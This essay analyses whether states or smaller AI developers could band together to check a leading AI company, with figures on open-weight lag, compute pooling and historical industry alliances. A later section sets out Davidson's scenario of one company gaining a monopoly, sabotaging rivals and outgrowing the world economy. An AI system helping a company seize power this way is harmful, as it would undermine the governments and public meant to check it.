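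On the other side, Davidson points out that a world with one dominant state has a single point of failure, and that middle powers could press both superpowers to slow down. Leicht argues that weakness can itself cause conflict, because countries that expect AI to ruin them might attack while they still can, or use their position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development.

A coalition is most dangerous when it changes the balance of power suddenly, because Powell's model predicts a preventive war in that case. A successful American-led bloc could confront China with such a change, and an attack on Taiwan would also hit the bloc's most important chip supplier. A treaty embargo could have a similar effect on either superpower. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a state that sees itself losing the race will consider a preventive attack.

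Kill switches are also risky because, like the sabotage threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, they give each side a reason to act first. The United States might try to disable the switches, and allies who noticed would have to use them or lose them.

Stockpiles of processors, open-weight models kept ready for emergencies and software that can move between cloud providers are much less threatening. They let a middle power withstand a cut-off but don't enable it to destroy anything in another country. They would make it harder for a superpower to coerce middle powers one at a time, though they would not stop it from building superintelligence. Governments could build them up gradually without first agreeing on a common enemy.

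## Applying the conditions to AI developers

Smaller AI developers can combine against a leader only if there is one, and in November 2026 the lead was narrow. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one score, but only at its most expensive setting. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, the top models all tied at 62 at a more reasonable setting. Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, was therefore about level with it. Developers of open-weight models were months behind both.

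### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Customers can use closed models only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the same gap with its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task a model can complete. Two other measurements cover only cybersecurity. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other is an October finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private tests.

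| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
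| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the smaller estimates understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. All the figures also leave out models that a leading developer keeps for its own use.

The gap between open and closed models was once much wider. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. In July, thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the Chinese model was about six months behind the best closed ones. But a month now matters more than it did then, because, as thezvi wrote, "the months are denser now".

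Mozilla estimates that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They may not hold, because followers partly learn from the leader. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. The blogger thinks distillation from Claude explains some of Kimi K3's performance, but far from all of it. An executive at its developer, Moonshot, credits original design instead. A follower that relies on distillation can get close to the leader but will struggle to pass it, and the leader can slow the follower down by restricting access to its models.

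The gap in money is much larger than the gap in ability. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May and that the company expected at least $10.9 billion in the second quarter. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that it raised another $81 billion in November, in the largest share offering in history. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, counts $500 billion in compute deals.

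Open models are popular but earn little. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, had open weights. Yet closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one area by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer may never see this feedback if its customers download the model.

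### Baker, Douglas and Amodei

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that, according to several people he trusted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called this "completely false". Baker thanked him for the correction but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it.

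Baker's wider complaint was that Amodei's push for regulation would concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, which Baker thought more dangerous than distributing it widely. Amodei called this a false choice. He argued that rules can apply to the largest developers and leave out small ones, citing two Californian bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, that exempt companies below thresholds for revenue or training. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Defends AI Regulation As Shield Against Corporate Monopolies* also reports his argument that open weights alone cannot spread power, because a few companies hold most of the chips needed to build frontier systems.

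David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was unconvinced. In a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied the remark. He also argued that rich industries often get governments to write rules that suit them.

The remark remains hearsay. Former and current staff have told the Washington Post about Amodei's vision of a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states, but that vision involves several companies, not one. Amodei is right about compute, because a free model is of limited use to a developer without the chips to run it or train a successor. Sacks's objection concerns who will write the thresholds, and an exemption for small companies protects a coalition only as long as legislators keep it.

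*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* gives a reason why people at Anthropic might expect one company to win. Small companies have traditionally beaten large ones by being cleverer or quicker. If a large company can start thousands of capable AI agents within hours, it can be as clever and quick as any start-up, so start-ups lose their main advantage.

### The open-weights letter

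The same essay describes "the first coalition of the largest AI companies", formed around open-weight models and "symbolically against Anthropic". It refers to Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed first, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Baker's own firm, Atreides, but not Anthropic.

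The letter's signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, fund shared datasets and tests, avoid premature restrictions on open models, and treat distillation as a normal technique. The letter names no company and doesn't commit the signatories to any action of their own, such as releasing a model, sharing chips or ending purchases from Anthropic.

Its main target was probably the US government. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on open weights. That worry was reasonable, since the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend Fable. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, links the timing to Kimi K3, whose success had led American officials to consider restrictions.

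Some hostility predated the letter. In 2025 Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). The letter also criticises dependence on a few closed models. Anthropic sells closed models, but so do OpenAI and Google, which both signed. Anthropic was isolated because it refused to join, so the letter is weak evidence that the industry is balancing against it.

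The signatories also want different things. According to Yicai, Nvidia sells more chips when more people build models, Microsoft wants to avoid depending on OpenAI (of which it is the largest shareholder), Meta wants to undercut competitors that charge for their models, and venture capitalists want cheap models for the start-ups they fund. These motives are enough for a joint letter, which takes almost no money or effort to sign, but they would be a poor basis for a joint project, in which each member would have to fund work that benefits the others.

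### A coalition that does share resources

Nvidia leads a smaller group that goes further by planning to build a shared model. The Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, has eight members, including the French developer Mistral, the search company Perplexity and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs (NVIDIA, 2026). Mistral and Nvidia would build the base model on Nvidia's computers. The others would contribute data, tests and expertise, and anyone could use the model. Members also keep building their own models.

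Like Britain against Napoleon, Nvidia is a rich organiser that pays for much of the effort. Yicai reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. That is $5.2 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic expected to earn in one quarter. Nvidia also sells chips to the leading developers, so it has only a limited interest in weakening them.

The coalition is slow by the standards of the field. On 1 December NVIDIA scheduled the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027, at least nine months after the coalition's founding announcement. At the rate Mozilla gives, the length of task that closed models can handle more than triples in that time. A coalition that aims to match today's leader will therefore be well behind when it finishes.

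### What developers can pool

| Members share | What they gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All can use the best member's model | If they publish it, the leader can use it too |
| Code and methods | They repeat fewer experiments | Each member's own lead depends on its secrets |
| Data and tests | Better models for specialised work | Contracts and customers' privacy |
| Technical standards | Customers can change supplier easily | Each member prefers its own design |
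| Compute | One larger training run | Members need the same chips for their own products |

Several developers can use the same model weights at once, but they can't do the same with a chip. Suppose a leader can put 40 units of compute into training a model and five followers have 12 each. If the followers train separately, their largest run is 12, less than a third of the leader's, and they duplicate much of each other's work. If they train one shared model, they can use up to 60. Matching the leader would take two-thirds of their combined compute, leaving a third for everything else.

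Few companies would agree to give up most of their chips, because they would have less to sell while they waited for the finished model, and their partners are also their competitors. A developer would want a guaranteed right to the model first, just as wary allies want to agree on how to divide the gains before they fight.

Competition law rules out some kinds of cooperation. In the United States and the European Union, competitors may generally do research and set technical standards together, but may not fix prices or divide up customers. A 1984 US law, which Congress later extended to joint production and standards bodies, reduces the damages that registered joint ventures might have to pay. An agreement among developers and chip suppliers to stop selling to the leader would be much riskier for them. Countries can impose an embargo on a rival, but a court could treat such an agreement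 between companies as an illegal boycott.

A coalition's secrets are also harder to keep than a single company's, as Kokotajlo argued.

Chip controls weaken open-weight developers in particular because the best of them are Chinese. None of the leading Chinese developers signed the July letter, so the American companies that defend open weights depend on non-signatories for the strongest examples of open-weight models. Interconnects reports that Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, though they can devote a larger share of it to training because fewer customers use their models. Moonshot still ran so short of compute in July that it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

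On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster that month. Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times quoted unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Each new model might still be about as close to the frontier at release as before, but its users would fall further behind because they would wait a year for the next one instead of six months.

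### Micro Channel and the Unix alliances

Computer companies have combined against a leader before, with some success. In 1987 IBM introduced Micro Channel, a new design for the slots that connect expansion cards to a personal computer. Existing cards did not fit it, and IBM wanted other manufacturers to pay for a licence. In September 1988 nine of them, including Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Epson and Olivetti, announced a rival design called EISA, which accepted the old cards.

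EISA sold mostly in servers and expensive machines. Ordinary computers kept the older slots until Intel's PCI replaced them in the 1990s. But Micro Channel never became the industry's standard either, so the nine companies checked IBM even though their own design did not win. They only needed to agree on a specification, and could go on competing rather than build a computer together.

In the same year, companies formed two rival alliances over Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned. AT&T was working closely with Sun Microsystems. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others feared that the pair would control Unix, so they founded the Open Software Foundation. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by forming Unix International.

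The political scientist Robert Axelrod and four co-authors modelled these choices in a 1995 paper. They assumed that a company gains more from a larger alliance but loses when its rivals, especially close ones, belong to it. Of the 256 ways to divide nine companies into two alliances, two were stable in the model, meaning that no single company would gain by switching. One of the two placed eight of the nine companies in the alliance they actually joined. If two divisions were picked at random, the chance that either would do as well would be at most 8%. The result is respectable, but it covers one case whose outcome the researchers already knew, and the model gave no basis for choosing between the two stable divisions.

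The Nemotron Coalition fits the model's assumptions fairly well. Most of its members work on different things, such as images, search or coding tools, so few of them lose much by helping another member. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are not in the coalition.

The Unix alliances also show how division can hurt a coalition. They did not merge until 1994, after Microsoft had launched Windows NT for many of the same customers.

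A coalition can win a contest over standards more easily than a race to build the most capable AI, because agreeing on a standard makes it more valuable to buyers. Suppose buyers rate the leader's design at 10 for quality and the other companies' designs at 7, and add one point for every 10% of the market that uses the same design. The leader has 25% of the market, so its design is worth 12.5. If the other companies, with the remaining 75%, agree on one standard, theirs is worth 14.5 and wins despite its lower quality. If they split evenly among three standards, each is worth 9.5 and the leader wins.

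In a capability race, support from 270 companies does not make a model better at a task. Developers can agree on standards, such as how AI agents connect to other software, that make it easy for customers to leave Anthropic or OpenAI. This would limit what a leader can charge, but it would do little to check a leader whose AI can do things that no other AI can.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

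Forethought's Tom Davidson describes how such a leader might come to produce more than everyone else combined. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its own research before its competitors do, then using the money its better models attract to buy most of the world's AI chips. Lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors could also help.

The monopoly would give the company nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work, adjusted for quality. But the company would still need factories, machines and robots to produce things. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy even at $1 trillion a year. The company would have to build machines that build more machines before another developer caught up.

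He assumes, generously, that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion (1 × 2⁹), more than the rest of the world has. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Capital doubles every | Time to pass $400 trillion from $1 trillion | From $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 8.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Three months | 26 months | 16 months |
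| Year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely. He expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could match humans at mental work, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He now thinks the relevant AI is the much more capable kind that would exist after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software. Such AI might design machines that copy themselves much faster, so he considers the scenario, which he had called unlikely overall, more plausible than he first did.

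The calculation also assumes that everyone else's capital stays constant. If the rest of the world's capital stock doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion after nine months, and the company would fall short. The company would need only a few more weeks, so growth elsewhere would only delay it.

The length of the monopoly matters more to a coalition. With today's gap of 93 days between the best closed and open models, a company whose capital doubled every month could double it three times, reaching about $8 trillion, or 2% of what the rest of the world has. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than that, so neither currently has a monopoly to exploit. Followers that stay within a few months of the leader can therefore prevent this outcome without overtaking it, provided they also have enough compute to put their AI to work. They lose that protection if the leader's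 research speeds up and the gap grows to nine months or more.

Davidson expects technological diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company's managers can refuse sales that would help its competitors.

### Whether copies of one AI coordinate better

Large organisations usually waste effort on meetings, misunderstandings and internal rivalry, which has helped smaller competitors survive. AI could reduce this waste. A commenter on the escape-velocity essay argued that copies of one developer's AI work together better than AI systems from different developers. If so, the reduction would mostly benefit the leader.

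Another commenter thought this would hold no matter how developers make their AI safe. An AI that reliably follows instructions can start copies of itself and delegate to them. An AI with stable values of its own can trust its copies because they share those values. Either way, making an AI more reliable also helps its copies coordinate. The essay's author accepted the argument.

Coalition members might reduce misunderstandings between their AI systems by using copies of one open-weight model. The systems would then understand each other about as well as the leader's do. But the members' interests would still conflict, so a copy that negotiates for Mistral should not simply trust one that negotiates for Perplexity. Copies also share the same faults, so a mistake or a successful attack could spread through the whole coalition at once, a risk the leader also faces.

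Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect between competing companies. In the compute example, the five followers have 60 units in total and the leader has 40, so the followers would fall level with the leader if they lost a third of their strength to poor coordination. If the leader's copies coordinate so much better that the followers' relative loss is more than a third, the followers' larger total is not enough.

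### Governments as a check

Unlike a group of developers, a government can order a company to stop selling a model, and it can break up the company, tax it or take it over. Davidson expects that a company building up its own industrial base would alarm governments, since factories can also make weapons. The company would have to keep governments from intervening for months through lobbying, court cases and efforts to make officials dependent on its services.

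That dependence may already have helped Anthropic in its 2026 disputes with the US government. The escape-velocity essay treats those disputes as an attempt to restrain a company that was becoming too powerful, and argues that Anthropic did well largely because the government needed its technology. A company can also try to shape the law. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems, although the bill also contained stricter rules for developers. Amodei supports government testing of frontier models before release, and of open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

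Testing could hurt a coalition of smaller developers if they had to pay as much for it as the leader. The White House reportedly told companies in August that open-weight models would be exempt from its planned tests. The exemption would help smaller developers keep up, but it would also let some very capable models skip a safety check, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

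The essay predicts that governments will have less power over a developer with a large lead than over two that are closely matched. With OpenAI close behind Anthropic, officials who fall out with one can turn to the other. If the race stays close, the essay argues, the most likely hegemon is a group within the US government together with a few key developers. A strong second developer would then keep any one company from dominating but would leave the government with more power over them all.
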